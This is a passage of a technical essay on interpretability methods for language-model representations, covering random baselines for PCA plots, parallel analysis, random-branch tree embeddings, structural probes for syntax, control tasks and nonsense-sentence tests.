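The approximation holds because the entries of EEᵀ are the inner products of the random vectors, which are close to 1 on the diagonal and close to 0 elsewhere. The two sides are equal in expectation over draws of E. In a single draw, the entry for points i and j is off by roughly |mᵢ||mⱼ|/√d, where |mᵢ| is the length of row i of M.

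PCA also centres the data by subtracting the average point, which is the same as multiplying X from the left by H = I − J/n, where I is the identity matrix and J is the n × n matrix of ones. The centred points are HX = (HM)E, so their Gram matrix, which determines the plot, is close to HMMᵀH. The plot therefore shows the leading eigenvectors of HMMᵀH, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, and the particular random vectors in E hardly affect it. This requires k to be much smaller than d and the leading eigenvalues to be clearly separated, since the order and direction of components with nearly equal eigenvalues depend on chance.

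Three points made from five random vectors u, v, w, s and t show how this works.

| Point | Recipe | Position in the plot (PC1, PC2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + v | (0.62, 0.71) |
| 2 | u + w | (0.62, −0.71) |
| 3 | s + t | (−1.25, 0) |

The diagonal entries of MMᵀ are 2 because each point is the sum of two vectors. The off-diagonal entry is 1 for the first two points, which share u, and 0 for the other pairs. After centring, the eigenvalues are 7/3, 1 and 0, so PC1 explains 70% of the variance and PC2 explains 30%. PC1 separates the third point from the first two. Any other draw of the five vectors in a few thousand dimensions would give almost the same plot, apart from reflections.

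In a fully random embedding, each item is an independent random vector, so M is the identity matrix. The centred MMᵀ is then H, which has the eigenvalue 1 repeated n − 1 times, so the n − 1 components explain equal shares of the variance. With three points, the plot is an equilateral triangle with 50% of the variance on each component.

### As many points as dimensions

Researchers often plot thousands of tokens, so there can be as many points as dimensions. The inner product between two random vectors is still small, but each point now has thousands of these inner products, and many of them add up along some directions.

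Vladimir Marčenko and Leonid Pastur worked out the size of this effect in 1967. Suppose the true variance is 1 along every axis and the axes are independent, so that the cloud is isotropic, meaning equally wide in all directions. Let n and d grow with a fixed ratio γ = d/n of at most 1. The eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix then spread over the interval from a = (1 − √γ)² to b = (1 + √γ)², with density

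f(λ) = √((b − λ)(λ − a)) / (2πγλ)

When n = d, the eigenvalues run from 0 to 4, so the top component of pure noise has four times the average variance, even though the underlying distribution has equal variance in every direction. With 1,000 points in 500 dimensions, the eigenvalues run from 0.09 to 2.91. *Mathematics of Data Science* warns that an analyst could mistake this spread for low-dimensional structure.

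The law also covers the case of fewer points than dimensions, which Dobriban and Owen (2017) describe in *Deterministic parallel analysis*. A fraction 1 − n/d of the eigenvalues is then exactly zero, and the largest is about (1 + √(n/d))² times the average of the nonzero ones. As d grows with n fixed, this factor falls toward 1, so the nonzero eigenvalues become nearly equal, as in the regular simplex.

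For 4,096 random points in 4,096 dimensions, PC1 explains four times as much variance as the average component, but that is still only about 0.1% of the total, and the plot shows a round blob. But a blob does not prove that the data lack structure. *Peter Hall's work on high-dimensional data and classification* (Samworth, 2016) cites a theorem of Persi Diaconis and David Freedman that, under mild conditions, most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look nearly normal.

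### When PCA can find a real direction

Suppose the cloud does have one special direction, u, along which the variance is 1 + β instead of 1. PCA can find this direction only if

β > √(d/n)

Above this threshold, the largest eigenvalue leaves the noise interval and settles near (1 + β)(1 + γ/β). Below it, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the interval, and PC1 tends towards a right angle with u, as *Sparse PCA* (2024) explains. PC1 then contains no information about u, even though that direction exists.

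Even above the threshold, PC1 only approximates u. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the squared cosine between PC1 and u as (1 − γ/β²)/(1 + γ/β). With 1,000 points in 500 dimensions, the threshold is 0.71, so a direction with β = 0.5 leaves the eigenvalues looking like those of pure noise. With β = 1.5, the top eigenvalue is about 3.3, although the true variance along u is 2.5, and PC1 is about 40 degrees away from u.

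In a model with 4,096 dimensions, PCA on 100 points can reveal only a direction with β above 6.4, while 10,000 points lower the threshold to 0.64. Averaging the points within each class can reveal weaker directions. If the 10,000 points are 100 occurrences each of 100 words, averaging each word's occurrences cuts the noise variance to a hundredth and leaves the differences between words intact, which multiplies β by 100. The threshold rises only tenfold, to 6.4, because 100 points remain. PCA on the averages can therefore reveal differences between words with an original β as low as 0.064, a tenth of what the single occurrences require.

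### Parallel analysis

Real noise rarely has the same variance on every axis, so the formula for the edge does not apply directly. The psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965 to simulate the noise instead, a method called parallel analysis. A popular later version shuffles the data themselves:

1. Run PCA on the centred data and record the variance of each component.
2. Shuffle the values within each column separately. Every coordinate keeps its own values but loses its relation to the other coordinates.
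3. Run PCA on the shuffled table, and repeat the shuffling, for example 19 times.
4. Keep PC1 if its variance exceeds that of every shuffled PC1, or their 95th percentile if there are many shuffles.
5. Compare PC2 with the shuffled second components in the same way, and stop at the first component that fails.

If the data have no real structure, their PC1 has a one in 20 chance of ranking above the PC1s of all 19 shuffled copies. Horn's own version drew random normal data with the same variances and compared each component with the simulated mean, which is easier to exceed than the highest of 19 shuffles. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) cites a comparison of 20 methods for choosing the number of components, in which parallel analysis and its variants did best. When parallel analysis errs, it usually keeps too many components.

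But a very strong component can hide weaker ones. Shuffling breaks up the strong component but leaves its variance in the columns, so the simulated noise becomes too large, and real but smaller components fail the test. Dobriban and Owen call this shadowing. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) still lists sensitivity to large signals as a weakness of existing versions of the test. Representations are at risk of shadowing because some models produce very long vectors for the first token. Dobriban and Owen subtract each strong component before testing the next, and they replace the shuffling with a computed noise edge, which is faster and gives the same answer every time.

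Another problem with parallel analysis is that it shuffles each column separately, so its result depends on the axes, which are arbitrary in the residual stream. Suppose an analyst first rotates the data onto its principal components, which preserves all distances. The first column then has the variance of PC1, and shuffling doesn't change it. The largest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is never smaller than the variance of any column, so every shuffled PC1 has at least as much variance as the real one. The test would reject every component, however strong. In the model's own coordinates, a component passes easily if it spreads over many columns but may fail if it lies along a single one.

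### Sparse-autoencoder features are not isotropic

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tested whether an isotropic normal cloud could describe the features that sparse autoencoders find in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. Each feature has a direction in the model's space. They treated these directions as a cloud of points, computed the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, and fitted a line to the 100 largest.

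The eigenvalues fell roughly as a power law instead of following the Marčenko–Pastur law. In a power law, the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to k raised to a negative exponent. The exponent was −0.47 in layer 12, near the middle of the model, compared with −0.24 in layer 0 and −0.25 in layer 24. At −0.47, the hundredth eigenvalue is about 11% of the first, and at −0.24 it is about 33%. For an isotropic cloud of 16,000 points in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, it would be about 90%. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer directions, but they do not explain where the power law comes from. The eigenvalues of the model's own activations declined much more slowly than those of the features.

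These results rule out an isotropic cloud, but not a single stretched normal cloud, which could have the same eigenvalues without any clusters or relations between concepts. The researchers therefore also estimated how much less spread out the features were, as measured by entropy, than a normal cloud with the same covariance. They found strong clustering, especially in the middle layers. However, their printed formula for the normal cloud's entropy gives the eigenvalues twice their correct weight. If their calculation does the same, the comparison between layers is unreliable.

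### Why isotropic noise is too easy to beat

Representations in language models are not isotropic, so almost any measurement of them will differ from isotropic noise. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the vectors of words in context are highly uneven in direction, to a degree that varies by layer. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an extreme case in Mamba, a language model that condenses the text so far into a running state. The final states for ten sentences about unrelated subjects had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, while averages of the model's token outputs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45.

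Such high cosines mostly reflect an offset that all the vectors share. Centring removes this offset but not uneven variance. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model whose 2,496 coordinates are almost uncorrelated, yet their standard deviations range from 1.05 to 11.3. In a sample of 16,000 vectors, 1,131 components held 90% of the variance, whereas an isotropic sample of that size would need about 2,000. The strongest directions may also have little to do with meaning. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) raises the concern that they largely reflect syntax and word frequency.

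Uneven variance also undoes the regular simplex. *The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data* (2008) notes that the simplex forms only if the variance is "diffuse", so that no few eigenvalues dominate. Take random normal vectors with covariance eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and let

D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

When D is large, the typical cosine between two unrelated vectors is about 1/√D. If one of 4,096 axes holds half of the total variance and the others share the rest equally, D is only about 4, too small for this approximation to be accurate. A direct calculation gives about 0.34, compared with 0.016 in an isotropic cloud.

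### Random clouds with the same covariance

A stricter baseline copies the covariance of the real data. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) uses it as its main comparison and treats a win over isotropic noise alone as weak evidence. The analyst computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the real vectors, then draws new points from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance:

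Z = μ + EΣ^½

Here E is a table of independent standard normal numbers with one row per point, and μ is added to every row. The new cloud keeps the centre, principal directions and average squared length of the original, but loses its clusters and any other pattern that a covariance matrix cannot describe. The normal distribution has the greatest entropy of all distributions with that mean and covariance, so it adds the least structure beyond these.

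In X = ME, the fixed table M on the left sets the relations between items, and their directions in space are random. The matched cloud Z = μ + EΣ^½ instead has unrelated items, with directions set by the fixed table Σ^½ on the right. It therefore has the same principal components and explained variance as the real data, apart from sampling error. Against this baseline, a dominant PC1 is evidence only of uneven variance. Evidence of further structure must come from the arrangement of the points, such as separate clusters, a curve, or labels in a meaningful order.

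The sampling error is large when there are few points. Sixteen fully random points have 15 principal components that each explain 6.7% of the variance. If an analyst fits a covariance matrix to them and draws 16 new points from it, the new points vary more in some directions than others by chance, and their PC1 typically explains about 22%. The method needs many more points than the dimensions they occupy, so it suits thousands of tokens better than a handful of class means.

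*Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* adds a second baseline that shuffles each coordinate separately, as parallel analysis does. This keeps the distribution of every coordinate, including any outliers, but removes the covariance between coordinates. If a result beats both baselines, the properties preserved by either one are not enough to explain it, though the two sets of properties together might be.

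A random baseline that matches the covariance of the real vectors can overturn a conclusion. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's vectors imperfectly, and earlier work called their errors pathological because replacing a GPT-2 vector with its reconstruction changed the next-token predictions far more than moving it the same distance in an isotropic random direction. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, instead moved the vector along the difference between two random vectors with matched covariance. This generally changed the predictions about as much as the autoencoder's errors did, though the agreement varied by layer. Using two real vectors had almost the same effect, so the covariance accounted for most of the difference in effect between real and isotropic directions.

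*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports a similar reversal in a comparison of six leading directions across model families. Their overlap was 0.698, compared with 0.025 after shuffling the words, which on its own would look like strong evidence of shared structure. But a stricter baseline that kept the size of each word's displacement and randomised only its direction gave an overlap of 0.636, leaving about 9% of the original figure unexplained.

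Comparing the data with a random cloud of the same covariance does not rule out every simple cause of a pattern. The random cloud discards all relations between particular items, including those that arise only because two sums contain the same random vector. If many points came in pairs like u + v and u + w, the partners would lie closer together than in any such cloud. A family tree built from random vectors would pass the test for the same reason, although no model had learned it.

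## Random branches: how a tree appears without learned syntax

Linguists often describe a sentence as a tree, which can serve as a plan for adding random vectors. In a dependency tree, every word except the root attaches to another word, called its head. For example, an article attaches to its noun, and a subject to its verb. The root is usually the main verb. The tree distance between two words is the number of attachments, or edges, on the path between them.

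Tree distance can differ sharply from distance in the sentence. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food." "Store" and "was" are neighbours in the sentence, so word order alone would suggest that the store was out of food. In the tree they are four edges apart, because the path from "was" to "store" goes through "chef", "ran" and "to". "Chef" and "was" are six words apart in the sentence but share an edge in the tree.

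### The structural probe

If a model's vectors contain such a tree, the distances between them might match the tree distances. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for this match in BERT and in ELMo, a slightly older language model built on a recurrent network. They did not expect to find it in the raw vectors, which contain much besides grammar. They therefore searched for a table of weights, B, that picks out the relevant part of the space when it multiplies every vector. For two words with vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, the probe's prediction of their tree distance is

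‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

which is the squared straight-line distance between them after the multiplication. Hewitt and Manning adjusted B step by step to bring these predictions as close as possible to the true tree distances in the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences with hand-made parses. One B had to serve for all sentences.

They then tested the probe on new sentences. They linked the words of each sentence by a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects every word with the smallest total predicted distance. They counted how many of the true edges this tree contained, and also measured the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

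| Source of the tree | True edges recovered | Correlation with tree distance |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, no probe | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| Probe on ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| Probe on averages of those vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| Probe on those vectors after an untrained recurrent network | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| Probe on ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
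| Probe on BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| Probe on BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 |

The baselines show that the probe cannot produce trees from just any vectors, but that it can score about 60% without learned syntax. A recurrent network with random weights reaches that score just by passing information between neighbouring words. Hewitt and Manning found that the resulting trees were mostly chains linking each word to the next, with simple deviations. The fairest measure of what training contributed is the 17-percentage-point gap between this network and ELMo's first layer, which has the same capacity.

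Hewitt and Manning's probe worked considerably better when it matched tree distance to the square of straight-line distance rather than to the distance itself, and they could not explain why. Coenen and colleagues set out to explain this, and their answer led them to the random-branch embedding.

### Why the distances need squaring

Only an unbranched chain can be placed so that the straight-line distance between any two nodes equals the number of edges between them. In a tree where a root R has three children A, B and C, each child is one edge from R and two edges from the other children. If straight-line distances equalled these numbers, A and B would be 2 apart and each 1 from R, so all three would lie on a straight line with R in the middle. The same is true of A, R and C. Both B and C would then sit at the point opposite A, at distance 0 from each other instead of 2. Every tree that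 branches has a node with three neighbours, so none has an exact placement.

Squared distances avoid the problem, because by Pythagoras the squares of perpendicular steps add up. Coenen and colleagues call a placement in which squared distance equals tree distance a Pythagorean embedding, and they prove that every tree has one. The construction gives each of the n − 1 edges its own axis. Put the root at the origin, and put every other node at its parent's position plus a step of length 1 along the axis of the edge between them:

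f(root) = 0

f(node) = f(parent) + e(node)

The path between two nodes m edges apart consists of m steps of length 1, each perpendicular to all the others. The squared distance between the nodes is therefore 1 + 1 + … + 1 = m, as required. Any other Pythagorean embedding of the same tree has the same distances, so it can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

No power below 2 works for every tree. Coenen and colleagues show this with a root that has k children. If the root is at the origin, each child lies at distance 1 from it, and at least one pair of children must have a squared distance of no more than 2 + 2/(k − 1), which approaches 2 as k grows. With a power of 1.5 in place of the square, every pair would need a squared distance of about 2.52, which is impossible with five or more children. Powers above 2 always allow a placement, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description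 of its shape.

The construction also fits Hewitt and Manning's finding that B performed no better with more than 64 or 128 dimensions. A Pythagorean embedding of n words occupies n − 1 dimensions, so 64 dimensions are enough for any sentence of up to 65 words. This does not prove that BERT uses the construction.

### Replacing the axes with random vectors

The Pythagorean embedding needs perpendicular steps of length 1. The random-branch embedding replaces these steps with random vectors, which nearly meet this requirement in a high-dimensional space. Each node lies at its parent's position plus a new random vector, drawn as in the fully random embedding, with a variance of 1/d in each of its d coordinates.

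The size of the resulting error follows in a few lines. Take two nodes that are m edges apart. The difference between their positions is a sum of m independent random vectors, some of them with a minus sign, which makes no difference to a symmetric distribution. Each coordinate of the sum is normal with mean 0 and variance m/d. The square of such a number has mean m/d and variance 2(m/d)². The squared distance adds up d of these squares, so

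mean = d × m/d = m

variance = d × 2(m/d)² = 2m²/d

standard deviation = m√(2/d)

In the 1,024 dimensions of BERT-large, two words at tree distance 5 have a squared distance of 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The standard deviation is 4.4% of the mean at every tree distance, which is small enough to distinguish consecutive tree distances unless the words are very far apart in the tree.

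The preprint by Coenen and colleagues gives a different standard deviation, √(m/2k), and does not define k. If k is the number of dimensions, the formula gives 0.05 in this example, less than a quarter of the correct value. No fixed k makes the formula correct for every m, because the true standard deviation grows in proportion to m, while the formula grows with the square root of m. The main text of their NeurIPS version describes the embedding without giving a standard deviation. The error does not affect their conclusion, since the correct value also shrinks towards zero as d grows.

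*bert tree* describes a gradual way to build a random-branch embedding. Every word starts at a random position and has its own random vector. At each step, every word moves closer to its parent's position plus that vector. Each move uses no information about the rest of the tree, but after enough steps the distances between all pairs of words are approximately right.

A transformer could plausibly do something similar, because attention adds material from one word's vector to another's. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that identified attention heads in BERT with a grammatical role, in most of which a word attends mainly to its syntactic head. Coenen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell from BERT's attention values alone whether two words share an edge. It was right 85.8% of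 the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not compare it with a classifier that used only the distance between the words, so some of this accuracy may come from most edges being short.

### A root with three children

The tree that has no exact placement is small enough that we can calculate its plot by hand. We put the root at (0, 0, 0) and the children at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Three pairs of points have a squared distance of 1 and three have a squared distance of 2, for a total of 9. Dividing by the number of points, 4, gives the total squared spread around the centre, 9/4.

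Along the diagonal direction (1, 1, 1), all three children are at 0.58 and the root is at 0. This direction contributes 0.25 of the total spread of 2.25. The remaining 2 lies in the plane perpendicular to the diagonal, divided equally between any two perpendicular directions in that plane. PCA therefore plots that plane. The children form an equilateral triangle with the root at its centre, and the two components explain 2 ÷ 2.25 = 88.9% of the variance. A random-branch embedding of the same tree in 1,024 dimensions gives nearly the same picture.

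Four fully random points form a nearly regular tetrahedron, and two components explain about 66.7% of the variance. Their plot can still look like the random-branch plot, because a tetrahedron seen from directly above one corner is also a triangle with a point in the middle. However, the item in the middle varies randomly between draws, whereas the random-branch embedding always puts the root there. With only four points, the percentage of variance explained and the consistency of the middle item across draws are better evidence than the shape.

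### The mixing matrix of a tree

In the formula X = ME for the random-branch embedding, E contains one random vector for each edge. Each word's row of M has a 1 for every edge on the path from the root to that word and a 0 for every other edge. For the root with three children, M is a row of zeros above a 3 × 3 identity matrix.

The inner product of two rows counts the edges that their paths share. The paths are the same from the root to the last common ancestor, the deepest node on both, and then separate. Each entry of MMᵀ is therefore the depth of the last common ancestor of two words, and each diagonal entry is a word's own depth.

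The sentence that Coenen and colleagues plot, "The field has reserves of 21 million barrels", provides an example. Hewitt and Manning trained their probe on trees in a scheme called Stanford Dependencies. In this scheme "has" is the root, "field" and "reserves" attach to it, "of" attaches to "reserves", and "barrels" attaches to "of". For four of the words, MMᵀ looks like this:

| | has | field | reserves | barrels |
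|---|---|---|---|---|
| has | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| field | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| reserves | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| barrels | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The squared distance between "field" and "barrels" is 1 + 3 − 2 × 0 = 4, and the path between them has four edges. Between "reserves" and "barrels", it is 1 + 3 − 2 × 1 = 2. The table therefore contains all the information about the tree that PCA needs. A hierarchy of word meanings, with "mammal" under "animal", has a mixing matrix of the same form.

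### Coenen and colleagues' four panels

Coenen and colleagues ran their example sentence through BERT-large, took the word vectors from layer 16 and multiplied them by Hewitt and Manning's matrix B. They plotted the first two principal components and drew a line between each pair of words joined by an edge in the parse tree. Beside this plot they put PCA plots of the exact Pythagorean embedding of the same tree, a random-branch embedding and a completely random embedding. Judging by eye, they found that BERT's plot clearly resembled the Pythagorean and random-branch plots. *bert tree* shows several draws of each random embedding, so readers can see how much the plots vary by chance.

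The mixing matrix used for the completely random panel does not encode a tree. If BERT's panel looks different from every random draw of that panel, the vectors plotted in BERT's panel contain at least some information about the tree.

The random-branch panel is a more demanding comparison because its embedding contains the tree, though nothing else. All its steps have the same length on average, and the step from a verb to its subject points in an unrelated direction each time. If BERT's plot looks like this panel, local steps from parent to child are enough to explain the visible shape, and the plot is not evidence of anything more elaborate. BERT could still have learned syntax even if the plots match, since it received only text, whereas Coenen and colleagues had to supply the parse to build the random-branch embedding.

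In Stanford Dependencies, "million" attaches to "barrels" and "21" attaches to "million", so the tree is a single chain from "The" to "21". The two largest eigenvalues of the centred Gram matrix of the tree's Pythagorean embedding are 6.57 and 1.71, out of a total of 10.5, so two components explain 79% of the variance, compared with 29% for eight fully random words. Coenen and colleagues do not report the percentage for BERT, which would have shown how close it comes to either figure.

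Because the tree is a chain, this sentence is also a poor test of syntax. The words along the chain are "The, field, has, reserves, of, barrels, million, 21", which is the order of the sentence with "barrels" and "21" swapped. Of the 28 pairs of words, 18 are the same distance apart in the tree as in the sentence. A random-branch embedding that chained the words in sentence order would produce the same plot with two labels swapped. That embedding would have been a useful fourth baseline, and for a sentence like the one about the chef, its plot would have looked clearly different from the tree's.

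An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of Coenen and colleagues' paper objected that the tree plots covered only one or two sentences. The reviewer also noted that the theorem about Pythagorean embeddings concerns one tree at a time, while BERT has to represent the same words in many different trees. Hewitt and Manning's scores partly address both points, because they were computed over a whole test set with a single matrix B. The evidence therefore comes from the scores rather than the plots.

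### What the probe and the drawn lines contribute

BERT's panel had an advantage over the random ones because only its vectors had passed through a B that Hewitt and Manning trained to turn vectors into trees. This matters because a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix is very flexible. A 25-word sentence gives 24 vectors, one for the position of each later word relative to the first. If the vectors from all the sentences total at most 1,024 and none is a linear combination of the others, some B sends each of them exactly where we want it. A probe could therefore fit about 40 such sentences perfectly, even if the word vectors were pure noise, and a plot of any of those sentences would show a flawless tree.

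Hewitt and Manning trained on about 40,000 sentences and tested on others, so their scores do not come from this kind of fitting. The right comparison for BERT's panel would be a test sentence plotted with a separate probe, trained the same way on an untrained network's vectors. Judging by the scores, that probe would recover about 60% of the edges, so its panel would look much more like a tree than the completely random panel does.

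The lines in the plots come from the parse, so they connect the right words even in the completely random panel. The vectors determine only how long the lines are and where they cross. Part of the tree that a viewer sees in BERT's panel therefore comes from the annotation. Hewitt and Manning's minimum spanning trees avoid this problem because their edges are derived from the vectors, so a viewer can see when an edge is wrong.

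### Edges of unequal length

In a random-branch embedding with 1,024 dimensions, every edge should have a squared length close to 1, with a standard deviation of only 0.044. Coenen and colleagues averaged the squared edge lengths in BERT separately for each grammatical relation. The averages ranged from about 1.2, for relations such as adverbial clauses, to about 2.5, for passive auxiliaries (the "was" in "was sold") and fixed expressions of several words. This spread is far too large to be chance, so BERT's trees differ from the ideal.

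It is less clear why they differ. Coenen and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent a quantity that ordinary dependency trees lack, as if some attachments were longer than others. A tree with weighted edges also has a Pythagorean embedding, in which each step's length is the square root of the edge's weight, so random vectors could imitate this too. *bert tree* mentions a simpler possibility, that the lengths reflect how far apart the words are in the sentence.

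The note also describes two common patterns in the plots. Prepositions lie unexpectedly close to related words with which they share no edge in the parse, such as "of" to "part", and two nouns that share an edge often lie too far apart. A mismatch between annotation schemes could produce both patterns. In Stanford Dependencies, "of" attaches to the noun before it, and the noun after it attaches to "of". In the newer Universal Dependencies, the two nouns share an edge and "of" attaches to the second one. Coenen and colleagues' results include at least one relation name from the newer scheme, "compound:prt". If they drew their trees in Universal Dependencies, the probe put "part" next to "of", and the two nouns two edges apart, because it was trained on Stanford Dependencies trees with those distances. This would not explain the long edges of passive auxiliaries, which attach to the verb in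 both schemes.

### A random probe for word senses

Coenen and colleagues ran a numerical control with random weights for word meanings, but not for syntax. They trained a second probe to bring occurrences of a word closer together when they have the same sense, such as "went" meaning "travelled", and to push different senses apart. They then assigned each new occurrence to the sense with the nearest average vector. With all 768 dimensions of BERT-base, the trained probe scored 71.3%, a probe filled with random numbers scored 70.7%, and the vectors without any probe scored 71.1%.

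The random probe does well because multiplying by a large random matrix roughly preserves distances. Its score shows that the senses were already separate in BERT's vectors and training the probe added almost nothing. The gap widens when the probe has to compress the vectors. With 16 dimensions, the trained probe scored 65.3% and the random one 61.0%, while always choosing a word's most frequent sense gives 64.8%.

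For syntax, training the probe matters much more. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found that structural probes identified grammatical links in BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B far more accurately than the raw distances between vectors did. The tree is therefore not visible in the overall arrangement of a model's vectors, and a PCA plot made without the probe is unlikely to show it. The main question is then whether a trained probe finds syntax or merely learns to parse.

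### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. A control task has the same inputs and possible answers as the real task, but its answers are random and fixed for each word in the vocabulary. For dependency trees, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word a rule that attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. If "reserves" was assigned the third rule, every occurrence of it attached to the last word of its sentence. No model could have learned these rules from text, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

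They applied this to ELMo with probes that pick out each word's head directly. A small neural network with one hidden layer found the right head 92.3% of the time, but it also followed the random rules 93.0% of the time, for a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler bilinear probe, which multiplies the two words' vectors through one table of weights, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the random one. High accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about a representation if the probe can learn random rules equally well.

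Hewitt and Liang did not run their control on the structural probe, which is more constrained because all its predictions must be distances in one space. ELMo's word vectors without context provide a similar check. They identify each word, which is all a probe needs to memorise rules about individual words. The structural probe recovered only 26.8% of the edges from them, so memorising words does not seem to be enough to produce its trees.

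Later work has questioned what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that fixed random labels make the task unlike natural language, where a word's role depends on its context. A lookup table that repeats each word's training label solves the control task without any learned weights. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. In a part-of-speech task, control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes were used on a randomly initialised model. A representation that makes words easy to identify therefore lowers a probe's selectivity, even if it also contains a lot of grammar.

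Despite these objections, control tasks remain in use, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. Selectivity is most informative when comparing several probes on the same representation, because identifying words is then equally easy for all of them.

### Sentences that make no sense

A probe may also find the right edges by relying on meaning. "Chef", "baked" and "pizza" are related in meaning in any order, and a probe that linked related words would recover part of the tree without using grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this by replacing words in parsed sentences with invented ones that have plausible English forms, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The parse stays the same, so a probe that uses only syntax should do just as well. They trained their probes on normal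 sentences and tested them on both versions.

The structural probe did worse on the nonsense sentences. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by the correlation between predicted and true distances, and compared it with a baseline that gives every sentence of the same length the same typical tree. On BERT-large, the probe's lead over this baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037. On RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, it shrank by 77%. On GPT-2, the probe scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 of a baseline that links neighbouring words in a chain. A different probe, trained to predict edges instead of distances, also lost accuracy, but on BERT it stayed 20 percentage points ahead of the best baseline.

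The models had never seen the invented words and may have represented them badly for that reason alone. In *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron*, Chervenak instead replaced the nouns, verbs and other content words of newspaper sentences with real words of the same grammatical type that rarely occur together, so that "The chef baked the tastiest pizza" might become "The desk considered the sincerest airplane". The share of edges that the structural probe recovered from BERT fell from 76.4% to 52.4%. In a smaller set, where two human raters had confirmed that the grammar was unchanged, the share fell from 78.2% to 56.6%.

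These scores are low. Hewitt and Manning recovered 48.9% of the edges in sentences from the same newspaper by linking each word to the next, and 59.8% with an untrained network. Chervenak used a different selection of sentences, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that BERT loses most of its advantage when the sentences lose their meaning. Accuracy fell more for edges between two content words than for edges that involve a word like "the" or "of", as one would expect if the probe had relied on meaning. But the probe also lost some edges between articles and nouns, which a change of meaning alone does not explain.

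Neither experiment shows that BERT lacks syntax. The probe learned from normal sentences, in which meaning and grammar usually suggest the same edges, so training did not require it to separate the two. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell note that a fair test of BERT would also train the probe on nonsense, but they did not have enough invented words to do so.

### Short edges and familiar heads

Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the probe's accuracy hardly depended on how surprising each word was to the model, given the words before it. This seems to conflict with the nonsense experiments, but the two results are compatible if a surprising word in a real sentence is still related in meaning to its head. "The chef baked the tastiest hat" ends unexpectedly, but "tastiest" and "chef" still fit the verb.

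Distance in the sentence had a much larger effect. Putting three words between the subject and the verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the noun next to the verb, "cat", caused errors. The probes also did worse on edges deep in the tree, and at a depth of ten they were no better than the raw distances between vectors.

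Vigneaux and colleagues broke the scores down by grammatical relation in five models, from BERT-base to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. The probes recovered fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries best, and adverbial clauses and loosely joined clauses worst. How far apart the words usually are in the sentence and how varied the heads of a relation are in meaning predicted most of the differences. The effect of varied meaning suggests that the representation of a relation like "object of" is not fully abstract, since probes should recover an abstract relation equally well for any verb.

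The ranking does not follow the edge lengths that Coenen and colleagues measured in BERT-large, where adverbial clauses had some of the shortest edges and passive auxiliaries some of the longest. An edge's length in the plot is therefore a poor guide to how reliably the probe finds it, because recovery depends on whether other words lie even closer.

Vigneaux and colleagues also repeated their analysis on a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on sentences with scrambled word order. This model could learn which words tend to occur together but very little about how they combine, and it reproduced none of the results. It is a stricter baseline than a random-branch embedding or an untrained network because it keeps the real model's design, training method and vocabulary and removes only the word order that English syntax depends on.

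## Word categories: when nonsense groups give the same geometry

Word meanings form trees too, since a dog is a kind of mammal and a mammal is a kind of animal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) claim that language models represent "mammal" as the vector for "animal" plus a step perpendicular to it, and that the vectors for mammals, birds and fish are the corners of a triangle. They tested this on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and on Llama-3-8B. The random-branch embedding also builds a tree from nearly perpendicular steps, so random vectors might produce this geometry as well.

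### What a category vector should do

To predict the next token, a model takes the inner product of its final vector for the text so far with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. A token is more probable when its inner product is larger. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 output vectors of 2,048 numbers each. These vectors don't depend on context, so each token has only one.

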